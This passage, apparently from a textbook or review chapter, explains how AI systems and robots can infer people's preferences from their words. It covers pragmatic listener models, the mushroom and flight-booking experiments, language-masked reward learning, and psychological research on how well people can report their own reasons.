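P_speaker(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln P_literal(w | u) − cost(u)

This is the noisily rational model with utterances in place of actions, so β now measures how reliably the speaker picks the more useful utterance. Finally, the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

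P_pragmatic(w | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | w) × P(w)

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." Bob takes her to mean that she did not eat all of them, although her statement would also be true if she had.

Suppose there were three cookies, and Alice could say she ate "none", "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives one, two and three cookies a probability of 1/3 each. If Alice ate all three, that listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all", but only 1/3 after hearing "some". With β at 1 and the words equally easy to say, she would then say "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option. When Bob hears "some", he therefore weights one, two and three cookies by 1, 1 and 1/4,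 which lowers the probability that she ate them all from 1/3 to 1/9. With β at 3, it falls below 2%.

Bob learned something from the fact that Alice did not say "all". He could do so only because he assumed that she knew how many she had eaten, that she could have said "all", and that she wanted him to know.

### Instructions and descriptions

In Alice's case the listener wants to know a fact. Sumers and colleagues apply the same method to a reward function. They imagine a guide who knows which mushrooms are good to eat and advises tourists. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid make no difference. Each patch holds three different kinds, and a tourist picks one.

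An *instruction* names an action, such as "take the spotted red one". A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks one at random. A *description* gives the value of a single feature, such as "green is +2". The literal listener discards every reward function that contradicts the description and then usually picks the mushroom that looks best.

Sumers and colleagues also change what the speaker is after. The guide cares about what the tourist ends up eating, and cares about the tourist's beliefs only as a means to that. How far ahead the guide must think depends on the *horizon*, H, the number of patches the tourist will visit on the strength of one piece of advice. At H = 1 the guide is standing beside the tourist for the only choice there is. A large H means that the tourist, or the AI, will be acting alone for a long time. The utility of an utterance is

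U(u) = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The present reward is what the listener can expect in the patch the guide can see, and the future reward is the average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the patch in view holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (worth −1) and a solid blue one (worth −2). With the settings in the paper, four things the guide might say work out as follows:

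| Utterance | Present reward | Future reward | Utility at H = 1 | Utility at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if the tourist will visit only one patch. If the tourist will visit four, the best of these options is to talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight and the tourist will have to choose blindly this time. In simulations, Sumers and colleagues find the same shift from instructions to descriptions as the number of patches to visit grows. The shift comes later when each patch holds more mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to pick out the best one.

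### Inferring how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A listener who knows the speaker's horizon, H, can infer the weights from the advice. The listener needs H because the same instruction means different things at different horizons. If a guide thinking only of this patch says "Take the spotted red one", that shows that spotted red beats the other two mushrooms here. The same instruction from a guide thinking of the next ten patches would suggest that spotted red is good almost anywhere.

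Overestimating how much a person is trying to teach can do harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two ways a robot can misread demonstrations. A literal robot assumes the person is just doing the task, which is a mistake if the person is teaching. A robot that expects teaching makes the opposite mistake if the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is always at least as bad as the first. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher who adapts to it as with a person who doesn't adapt. With a person who doesn't adapt, it also does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, which is the robot making the second mistake.

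Data from 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles supported this. The plain reading did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation does more harm to a robot that expects to be taught.

Sumers and colleagues respond by making the horizon one of the unknowns. Their listener infers H and the weights θ together and then sums over H:

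P(θ | u, patch) ∝ Σ_H P_speaker(u | θ, patch, H) × P(H) × P(θ)

Guides who think only of the current patch favour instructions, while those who think further ahead favour descriptions. The listener can therefore use the form of the advice to infer H, how far ahead the guide is thinking, and so it generalises more cautiously from an instruction than from a description.

### The mushroom experiment

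To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists. The guide saw one patch and an itinerary showing whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). Guides chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They never saw what the tourist did with the advice, so they had to judge for themselves what would help.

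The 2,772 utterances included 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. More than nine in ten guides used both kinds. They preferred instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions when there was more than one, as the model predicts.

The researchers then gave these utterances to several listeners and measured how much reward each listener would earn in an average future patch. A perfect chooser would earn 1.75. The researchers also let each listener keep learning by trial and error, and measured how much less reward it earned over 25 picks than it would have by always choosing best.

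| Listener | Reward per future patch | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon slightly outperformed the one that was given it, presumably because people did not always speak as their itinerary implied. Even a listener that assumed a fixed and often wrong horizon outperformed the literal one. This does not necessarily contradict Milli and Dragan, because the two studies use "literal" differently. Their literal robot inferred a reward function from what the person did, whereas the literal listener here learns nothing about rewards from an instruction and picks at random when the named mushroom is missing, so it is much easier to outperform.

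Pragmatic interpretation added 0.42 points per patch when the guide gave an instruction but lost 0.07 when the guide gave a description. As the mushroom table shows, "spotted is +2" gets better results than the truth, so a speaker who cares only about results should exaggerate. The pragmatic listener expected this and did not take the stated values at face value. But people nearly always picked the true description, so the literal listener did better by believing them.

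### What "the JetBlue flight" says about price

The second model from 2022 deals with freely worded requests. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," when that flight is expensive. The customer called it "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline mattered more than the price. An agent that looked only at the booking might conclude instead that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights.

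Their speaker has two aims, getting the right flight now and describing the preference for next time:

P_speaker(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is high for words that would lead an agent to book the flight this customer likes best. P_reward is high for words that people with this customer's preferences tend to use, whatever flights are available. The weight α measures how nearsighted the speaker is. When α is 1, the customer cares only about today's flight, and when α is 0, the customer cares only about conveying a general preference.

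A small example shows what the wording does. There are two flights, an expensive JetBlue one and a cheap Delta one. A customer either likes JetBlue (worth 2 points) or does not care about airlines, and either prefers high fares or prefers low ones (worth 1 point). All four combinations are equally likely at first. (Preferring high fares is odd, but Lin and colleagues gave their players random preferences, so some of them did.)

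Three of the four customers would book the JetBlue flight, all but the one who likes low fares and does not care about airlines. Two of those three prefer high fares, so the booking alone raises the probability of that preference from 50% to 67%.

The customer's words also give evidence about their preferences. Suppose a customer who is only picking out the flight is equally likely to call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", while one who is describing a preference names their strongest one. With α at 0.5, either customer who likes JetBlue says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The customer who only likes high fares says it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. After the customer says "the JetBlue flight", the probability that they prefer high fares is (0.75 + 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25), or 57%. It would have been 80% if they had said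 "the expensive flight".

So the wording removes most of the false impression that the booking gave. The agent should remain nearly undecided about the customer's price preference, because a customer who likes low fares may have liked JetBlue more.

Lin and colleagues paired online workers as customer and assistant. Each customer was assigned preferences over eight flight features. In each of six rounds, the customer described what they wanted from a set of three flights. The assistant earned 25 points for a correct booking, lost 100 for a wrong one and could give up 20 to ask for help. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, ranging from "jetblue one" to long accounts of which airlines and stopovers the customer would tolerate.

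Lin and colleagues then tested how often a model's inferred preferences picked out the customer's best flight in new sets of three, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The model was right 52.8% of the time when it used only the flight the words referred to, 57.8% when it used only the words as a description of preferences, and 59.1% when it used both. The first method represents the earlier practice of turning language into actions and then actions into rewards. Using both improved accuracy over that method by 12% in relative terms, but by only 1.3 points over using the description alone.

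Knowing three of the customer's eight preferences exactly and nothing about the other five would give 60.2%, so a lot remained unlearned. The 91 test games were also the ones with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best.

Part of the difficulty is that α stayed at 0.5 for everyone, although people varied in how far ahead they looked. The model could learn little from "the cheaper the better" beyond which flight to book. Someone who said they would never fly with Delta or American was clearly looking further ahead. A model that knew which of the two readings would work better in each round would have reached 62.9%.

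### What silence means

When a customer mentions the airline but not the price, the pragmatic listener infers that price is less important to the customer. It generally treats unmentioned features this way, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned a feature that mattered much. Bob used the same reasoning when he doubted that Alice had eaten all the cookies. Similarly, given "green is +2", Sumers and colleagues' listener lowers the probability that any texture is worth +2 or −2.

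An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), built this assumption into an artificial learner. The researchers had 104 pairs of people play a game in which a teacher sent chat messages to a learner collecting coloured shapes. One of the artificial learners they then built treated features the teacher had not mentioned as not useful and let their weights decay towards zero. It performed nearly as well as human learners, and better than a version that used only what teachers had said.

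The assumption suits these experiments because the teachers had all the information they needed in front of them. A mushroom guide could look up the value of every feature at any time and chose what to say from a complete list. The flight customers also had their preferences on hand. Lin and colleagues found that these customers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, which helps a listener who draws conclusions from what goes unmentioned. Outside such games, people have to think of what matters to them and find words for it.

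In the earlier example of a robot learning to carry coffee past a laptop, the teacher says, "Keep the cup upright," and nothing about the laptop. Suppose a teacher who cares about the laptop and has it in mind would mention it 80% of the time, and one who doesn't care never would. If we start from even odds and assume she has the laptop in mind, her silence makes it 5 to 1 that she does not care, a probability of 83%. But even a teacher who cares might have only a 30% chance of thinking of the laptop while giving instructions. Such a teacher would stay silent with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the probability that the silent teacher does not care would be only 57%.

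Like her demonstrations, the teacher's instructions don't show whether she is indifferent to the laptop or just fails to think of it. They reveal only how often she mentions it, which is the chance that she thinks of it times the chance that she then says so. If she mentions it in 24% of her instructions, she may think of it 30% of the time and mention it 80% of those times, or she may think of it every time but seldom find it worth mentioning. A robot that takes silence for indifference may make the same mistake twice, since a teacher too busy with the cup to steer clear of the laptop may also be too busy to mention it.

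### A speaker with limits

The framework has room for such a speaker. Scontras and colleagues describe a version in which each utterance has a *salience*, meaning how easily it comes to mind:

P_speaker(u | w) ∝ salience(u) × exp(β × U(u, w))

Salience is outside the exponential because being more rational does not make a word easier to think of. If "all" comes to Alice's mind half as easily as "some", the probability that she ate every cookie falls from 1/3 to 1/6, instead of to 1/9 as before. If Alice is a small child who does not know the word "all", its salience is zero and the probability stays at 1/3, so Bob learns nothing from her not using it. Similarly, if the father with the uneven plaits wants them tighter at the top but has no word for that, a listener can learn nothing from his not mentioning it.

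Scontras and colleagues also cover speakers who do not know enough to say more. Someone who has seen only a plate with crumbs on it may say that John ate some of the pizza because they do not know whether he ate all of it. In experiments by Goodman and Stuhlmüller, listeners were less likely to conclude "not all" when they knew that the speaker had seen only part of the evidence. So people read less into silence when they can see a reason for it. Tact is another reason. A guest who says nothing about the salt in the soup may care about it a great deal but want to be polite. The framework represents tact by letting speakers value a pleasant message as well as an accurate one.

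With a limited speaker, a mention is still strong evidence, because a teacher who brings up the laptop very probably cares about it, but silence is weaker evidence than before. As with Maria's small talk, it also matters whether the occasions are independent. If the teacher has a fresh 30% chance of thinking of the laptop each time, ten instructions that don't mention it make it 94% likely that she does not care. If instead the laptop never occurs to 70% of the teachers who care, ten such instructions make it only 59% likely, and a hundred would add almost nothing.

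The robot cannot get the 30% figure from her instructions alone. It might check whether the laptop is in her line of sight, or whether people who care about their laptops mention them when reminded. It could also mention the laptop and see what she says, so that her response doesn't depend on whether she thinks of it unprompted.

### Omissions and large language models

The models of 2022 depended on a fixed menu or on networks trained for a single task. Large language models accept any wording, so the practical question now is whether they draw the right conclusions from it. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies in which these models still struggled to infer what speakers leave unsaid, and trains them to compare what a speaker said with what that speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The models thus learn from examples to reason like the pragmatic listener.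 They would also learn that listener's weakness if the comparison never included a speaker who meant to say more and failed.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested three models from 2025 on omissions of this kind. The models build with blocks, so they infer a missing detail rather than a lasting preference. An instruction might call for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" next to it, without giving its height. The natural guess is that the yellow stack is as high as the green one. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves a detail out only when the natural guess is right. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out just as many details, but the guess is right in only four of 12 cases.

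All three models made the natural guess with Pia 89% to 98% of the time. Their reported confidence was lower with Lisa, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. They had detected, to varying degrees, that her silences were unreliable.

In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question about the missing detail lost 5. A builder should never question Pia but should always question Lisa, because with Lisa asking earns a net 5 points each time, while making the natural guess loses about 3 on average. The models made little use of this difference between the speakers. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked each about 12 questions, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5, with accuracies of 85.6% and 89.4%. Human builders who asked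 any questions asked them in 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered.

Afterwards, all three models noted that Pia was easier to follow than Lisa, but they wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. Bila and colleagues had designed the two speakers to leave out information equally often. The speakers differed only in whether a listener could safely infer what was missing.

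## How do words show which parts of a demonstration or choice mattered?

When a person shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop, her demonstration teaches it how to carry the cup, including the speed and curve of the path, but not which of these details she cares about. If she says "Stay away from the laptop", she tells the robot one thing that matters but almost nothing else about the path. Several recent methods combine the two, using words to find out which features matter and behaviour to find out how the person trades them off.

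The division helps because a handful of demonstrations contains many coincidences, such as the shopper's nearest stall also being the cheapest. If somebody sat beside the laptop in every run, an AI cannot tell from the runs alone whether the teacher was avoiding the person or the laptop.

### Ignoring what the words leave out

In *Masked IRL* (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) build this division into how they train a reward function. Their robot arm delivers a mug across a table that also holds a laptop, with a person nearby. At each moment, 19 numbers describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop, the table and the person.

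GPT-4o, a large language model, first receives the instruction and a description of these numbers. It marks each number 1 if it is relevant to the instruction and 0 if not. The list of marks is called the *mask*. For "Stay away from the laptop", the correct mask has a 1 for the positions of the hand and the laptop and a 0 for everything else.

A neural network then learns the reward function. The instruction is one of its inputs, so a single network can serve many people with different preferences. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

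total loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss

The demonstration loss is small when the noisily rational model gives the demonstrations a high probability. To compute the masking loss, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each number marked 0 and measures how much the reward changes. If a number is irrelevant, changing it should not change the reward. The constant λ sets the weight of the masking loss relative to the demonstration loss.

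As a simplified example, suppose the reward depends on distances instead of positions. It is one weight times the cup's distance from the laptop plus another weight times its distance from the person. If the two distances were always equal in the demonstrations, the demonstrations determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 2, the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well. The instruction mentions only the laptop, so the language model marks the distance from the person as irrelevant. The random amounts average one half, so the three pairs have masking losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. Training therefore settles on the first pair, in which only the distance from the laptop matters.

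Deleting every number marked 0 would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove information for good, whereas strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty. Hwang and colleagues found that deletion worked poorly with masks from the language model, especially when there were many demonstrations.

They tested the method on simulated people who might care about the mug's tilt and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each simulated person wanted more of a feature, wanted less of it or did not care, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the person who cares about nothing. After training, the researchers gave the network pairs of new paths and counted how often it favoured the one the simulated person would prefer. It did up to 15% better than an earlier method that used the instruction only as an input. The earlier method needed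 on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, moving it by hand to follow preferences the researchers had assigned them. The researchers then used the learned reward functions to choose the best of the test paths. With masks from the language model, the new method had 45% lower regret than the earlier method, and with perfect masks it had 59% lower regret.

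### Working out what "Stay away" refers to

People often leave out the object and just say "Stay away". Hwang and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-5, to identify what is missing. They give it the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask for a clearer command that would explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the teacher took a wide path around the table, the answer should be "Stay away from the table". If the demonstration avoided several things, the model returns a command for each.

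The researchers tried this with commands that lacked an object ("Stay close") or consisted of nothing else ("Table"). The correct command was among the model's suggestions 76.4% of the time. They also measured how clarification affected the masks:

| Instruction | Share of marked parts that were relevant | Share of relevant parts that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
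| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification made the language model less likely to mark irrelevant things as relevant. The right-hand column shows no improvement, although Hwang and colleagues say clarification improved every measure. The model still missed about one relevant part in ten, and in those cases training pushed the reward function to ignore something the simulated person cared about. Even so, clarification improved the learned rewards. On unfamiliar preferences, the new method with clarified commands did 21.4% better than the earlier method with vague commands. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

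Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path only works if the teacher left the shortest path on purpose. Suppose her words refer to the laptop, but she is too busy keeping the cup level to steer round it, and she drifts away from the table because her elbow is stiff. The comparison then wrongly suggests that she meant the table. Because the robot uses her behaviour to interpret her words, its interpretation will reflect any incapacity that shaped her behaviour.

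Even when the instruction is clear, a teacher's mistakes can distort what Masked IRL learns. If she says "Stay away from the laptop" and then carries the cup close to it, a listener would normally conclude that she slipped. In the notation used for the coffee robot, her words show that the laptop's weight θ is not zero, so a product βθ near zero must come from a low β. Masked IRL cannot represent this difference because it has no separate β for each feature. A mark of 1 allows the reward to depend on the laptop but does not require it to, so her careless runs still lower the learned weight. More careful runs by other teachers who gave the same instruction may offset this, since they all train the same network.

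### Correcting the list of features

A robot can work from a short list of meaningful features instead of raw positions, and people can correct that list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents one such system, called FLEX. A person watches what the robot plans to do and types a correction, which a language model uses to edit the list.

When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds distance from the laptop to the list of features. It then widens this to distance from electronic devices, so that the robot will also avoid a phone, and removes distance from a wooden bowl as irrelevant. The robot then uses demonstrations to fit weights for the features on the new list. FLEX uses the correction only to identify which features matter, so the word "further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect on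 the weight.

The first tests used seven situations in a simulated grid world, each requiring a different combination of edits. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. In the situation that required all three edits, it scored 0.99. A system that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and could only remove features scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.78. In a simulated series of five corrections, FLEX learned the preference after one or two, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

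Twelve people then used three of the systems. They rated FLEX better than the system that could only add features at understanding what they meant, performing the task and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had shown them the path the robot should take, so they were correcting the robot towards somebody else's preference.

The widening step relies on the language model's common sense about why people want things. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would protect a phone too. But someone who worries about her laptop only because it holds her unfinished thesis may not mind the robot carrying coffee near her phone. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

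### Reasons attached to choices

People can also teach a robot by watching two recorded runs and saying which is better. This takes neither strength nor skill at moving a robot arm, so it removes some kinds of incapacity. A person may still overlook something or not know that it matters. But each choice provides at most one bit of information.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026; a different Hwang) gives the example of someone who wants a robot to fetch a box large enough for toys. In every pair of runs she compares, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A model that learns to prefer red will predict all her choices, but a robot using that model will fetch a small red box when a large blue one is available.

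Their method, ReCouPLe, lets the person attach a reason to each choice, such as "it avoids collisions" or "the cube is larger". A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers, or vector, v. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the description of the task into a vector t and the reason into a vector q. The reward of the run is v·t, meaning that the program multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. ReCouPLe then splits v into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

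v_reason = (v·q / q·q) × q

v_rest = v − v_reason

The reward splits in the same way, into v_reason·t and v_rest·t. The first is the part of the reward that the stated reason explains.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, for size and redness. Let t be (1, 1), and let the reason "the box is larger" give a q of (1, 0). Partway through training, the run with the large red box has the vector (2, 3), so it scores 2 for size and 3 for colour. The run with the small blue box has the vector (1, 0) and scores 1 for size. Ordinary training compares the totals, 5 and 1, which make the person's choice 98% likely, so it has little left to correct. But if the colours are swapped, the large blue box scores 2 and the small red one scores 4, so the robot fetches the wrong box.

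ReCouPLe requires the size part alone to explain the choice. Size scores of 2 and 1 make the choice only 73% likely, so training increases the difference between them. Training also reduces the difference in colour by penalising the squared difference between the remaining parts, which is (3 − 0)², or 9. A further penalty stops the network from moving the whole reward into the direction of the reason. In the real system, no number stands for size, and the direction comes from the wording of the reason.

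In a looser version, the remaining parts may differ between the two runs, but training encourages the part that matches the reason to differ more.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested both versions with a simulated robot arm and two cubes, where the right choice was always the run in which the robot handled the larger cube. The larger cube was always red in two of the four tasks and always blue in the other two, and the test swapped the colours. When the model learned from camera images, it identified the better run this often:

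| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons used as a second score | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 5% means the model had learned to choose by colour almost every time. Training on all four tasks helps even without reasons, since colour no longer predicts the right choice across tasks. ReCouPLe helped less, and less consistently, when the model received exact positions instead of images. On the pulling task, the strict version scored 86%, while a model trained on the four tasks without reasons scored 91%.

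The strict version does not need a reason for every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, it scored 78% on picking with swapped colours, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. Replacing the single sentence "cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases raised the strict version's accuracy from 82% to 87%.

A second set of experiments used several reasons and tested whether they carried over to a new task. The two versions scored 66% and 63% on that task, compared with 55% without reasons. A program generated these reasons too. It calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred run, then sampled a reason with probability proportional to the exponential of that amount, so components that mattered more were more likely to be named.

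### When a person leaves something out

All three methods need less data because they treat some features as irrelevant, which also creates their main risk. If a person cares about a feature but does not mention it, or mentions it and the language model wrongly discards it, the robot will behave as if the person were indifferent to it. As the flight and mushroom examples showed, silence is weak evidence of indifference unless the speaker had the feature in mind.

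Masked IRL can even discard evidence the robot already has. Suppose the coffee teacher says only "Keep the cup upright", but tends to give the laptop a little extra room when she can spare the attention. A robot that learned from her demonstrations alone would give the laptop a small weight. If the mask marks the laptop as irrelevant, the penalty pushes that weight towards zero.

Suppose that avoiding a collision makes a robot's run better by 2 points and finishing sooner makes it better by 1. If the person explains their choice by saying "it avoids collisions", the strict version of ReCouPLe learns that speed made no difference. When the robot later has to choose between two runs without collisions, one of which finishes sooner by the same amount as before, it rates them equally, though the person would pick the faster one 73% of the time.

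The simulated people in the second set of experiments largely avoided this problem because the program sampled their reasons. With those two differences, they would name speed 27% of the time, so it would come up often over 2,000 choices. A real person who always gives her main reason would never name speed. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues recommend the looser version when many reasons may lie behind a choice, and it would cause less harm here.

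A robot could also use degrees of relevance. When the coffee teacher might not have thought of the laptop, her silence made it only 57% likely that she did not care about it. In that case, the robot could apply 57% of the penalty instead of all of it. Hwang's group suggests adding uncertainty to the masks in future work, though it does not propose this rule.

The language model's common sense may also help if it marks the laptop as relevant because coffee damages electronics. But it is least useful for unusual preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs to be told about. Such guesses could not improve the results in the experiment with vague commands, because each simulated person cared about only one feature.

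No one in these experiments explained a preference of their own. Programs wrote the instructions and reasons in some tests, and in others people acted on preferences that researchers had given them. The methods' success in a real kitchen would therefore depend partly on how well people know their own reasons.

### Reasons that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, people explain their actions by reporting what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than by looking inward. Their explanations are right only when the real cause was noticeable and plausible.

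Part of the evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing what they said about themselves. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they did not report less fear of snakes when asked.

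In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had defended. When the experimenters asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, apparently unaware that it had changed.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised Nisbett and Wilson's review as selective and argued that participants' guesses about what the experimenters expected could explain the data. The experiments also relied on hidden influences that few people would think of, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people's reports to fail in such cases. The experiments are weaker evidence about the reports of a teacher who moves a cup away from a laptop in plain view.

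In a choice blindness experiment, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who later said they had noticed something.

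Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would have noticed such a trick.

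The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them before a second taste or smell. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that later experiments found the effect even when they accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

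These experiments show that a robot cannot use confidence or detail to tell real reasons from invented ones. If the robot misrecords a choice and then asks for the reason, the person may also give a convincing reason for the wrong option. ReCouPLe would then learn from a wrong choice and a reason that supports it. The experiments do not prove that people's explanations of their real choices are wrong. Some people whose photographs had been swapped still gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so they had some memory of why they chose it.

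### People often know what they weighed

Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that had nine attributes each, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

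The average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. In a third study, people chose between films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and it was 0.57. About half the people in the housing studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without people like this, the three correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

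People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed them all or just counted the ones on which a home was better. Between 35% and 47% reported their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves as an outsider would. They showed new participants all the choices an earlier participant had made and paid them to work out that person's weights. These observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, with average correlations that were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. So people's own reports contained information that human observers did not get from 100 choices and general knowledge.

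This is evidence that words can add to what a robot learns from watching, and they matter most where common sense would give the wrong answer. The result surprised specialists too. Of 147 decision scientists, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80 for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44.

However, conditions were favourable because the homes appeared as tables of labelled attributes and the researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured personal traits, including people's sense of how well they knew themselves, reliably predicted it.

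*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found a weaker match between the weights in parents' choices and their ratings of importance, with an average correlation of 0.39 over seven attributes. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.80, because it measures whether parents who rated an attribute highly gave it more weight than other parents did. The figures from Morris and colleagues measure whether one person got the relative weights of her own attributes right. The school study also calculated that about 16% of choices would have been different if parents had applied the weights they stated.

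Both studies check people's reports against their choices, which limits what the studies can show about incapacity. A weight fitted to choices is again a product of how much a person values something and how reliably she acts on it. Suppose a woman badly wants a quiet home but keeps overlooking the line about traffic. If she says that quiet matters to her, her report counts as an error because it doesn't match her choices, even though an agent looking for a home for her needs to know it. If she says that traffic played no part in her choices, her report counts as accurate, but an agent that took this to mean she didn't care about noise would find her a flat on a main road.

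### Which reasons to trust

The evidence supports trusting a person's reason for a choice most when it names a visible feature and the person has just made the choice and still remembers it correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also expected such reports to be accurate, but they thought people arrived at them by guessing well. People's statements about which features mattered, and roughly how much, deserve more trust than their accounts of how they combined those features. Their claims that a subtle influence had no effect deserve little trust.

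How much a robot can learn from a reason also depends on whether the person would have given it anyway. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that size or colour determined the choice of toy box, and the person will say either "it's larger" or "it's red". If size determined the choice, she says "it's larger" 90% of the time. If colour did, she might still say so 60% of the time, because size is the sensible reason for choosing a toy box. Hearing "it's larger" therefore raises the odds in favour of size only to 1.5 to 1. Hearing "it's red" raises the odds in favour of colour to 4 to 1, because she would say that 40% of the time if colour determined the choice but only 10% of the time if size did. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about how people explain themselves, an unexpected reason is therefore better evidence than an obvious one. A language model relying on common sense is also most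 likely to discard unexpected reasons.

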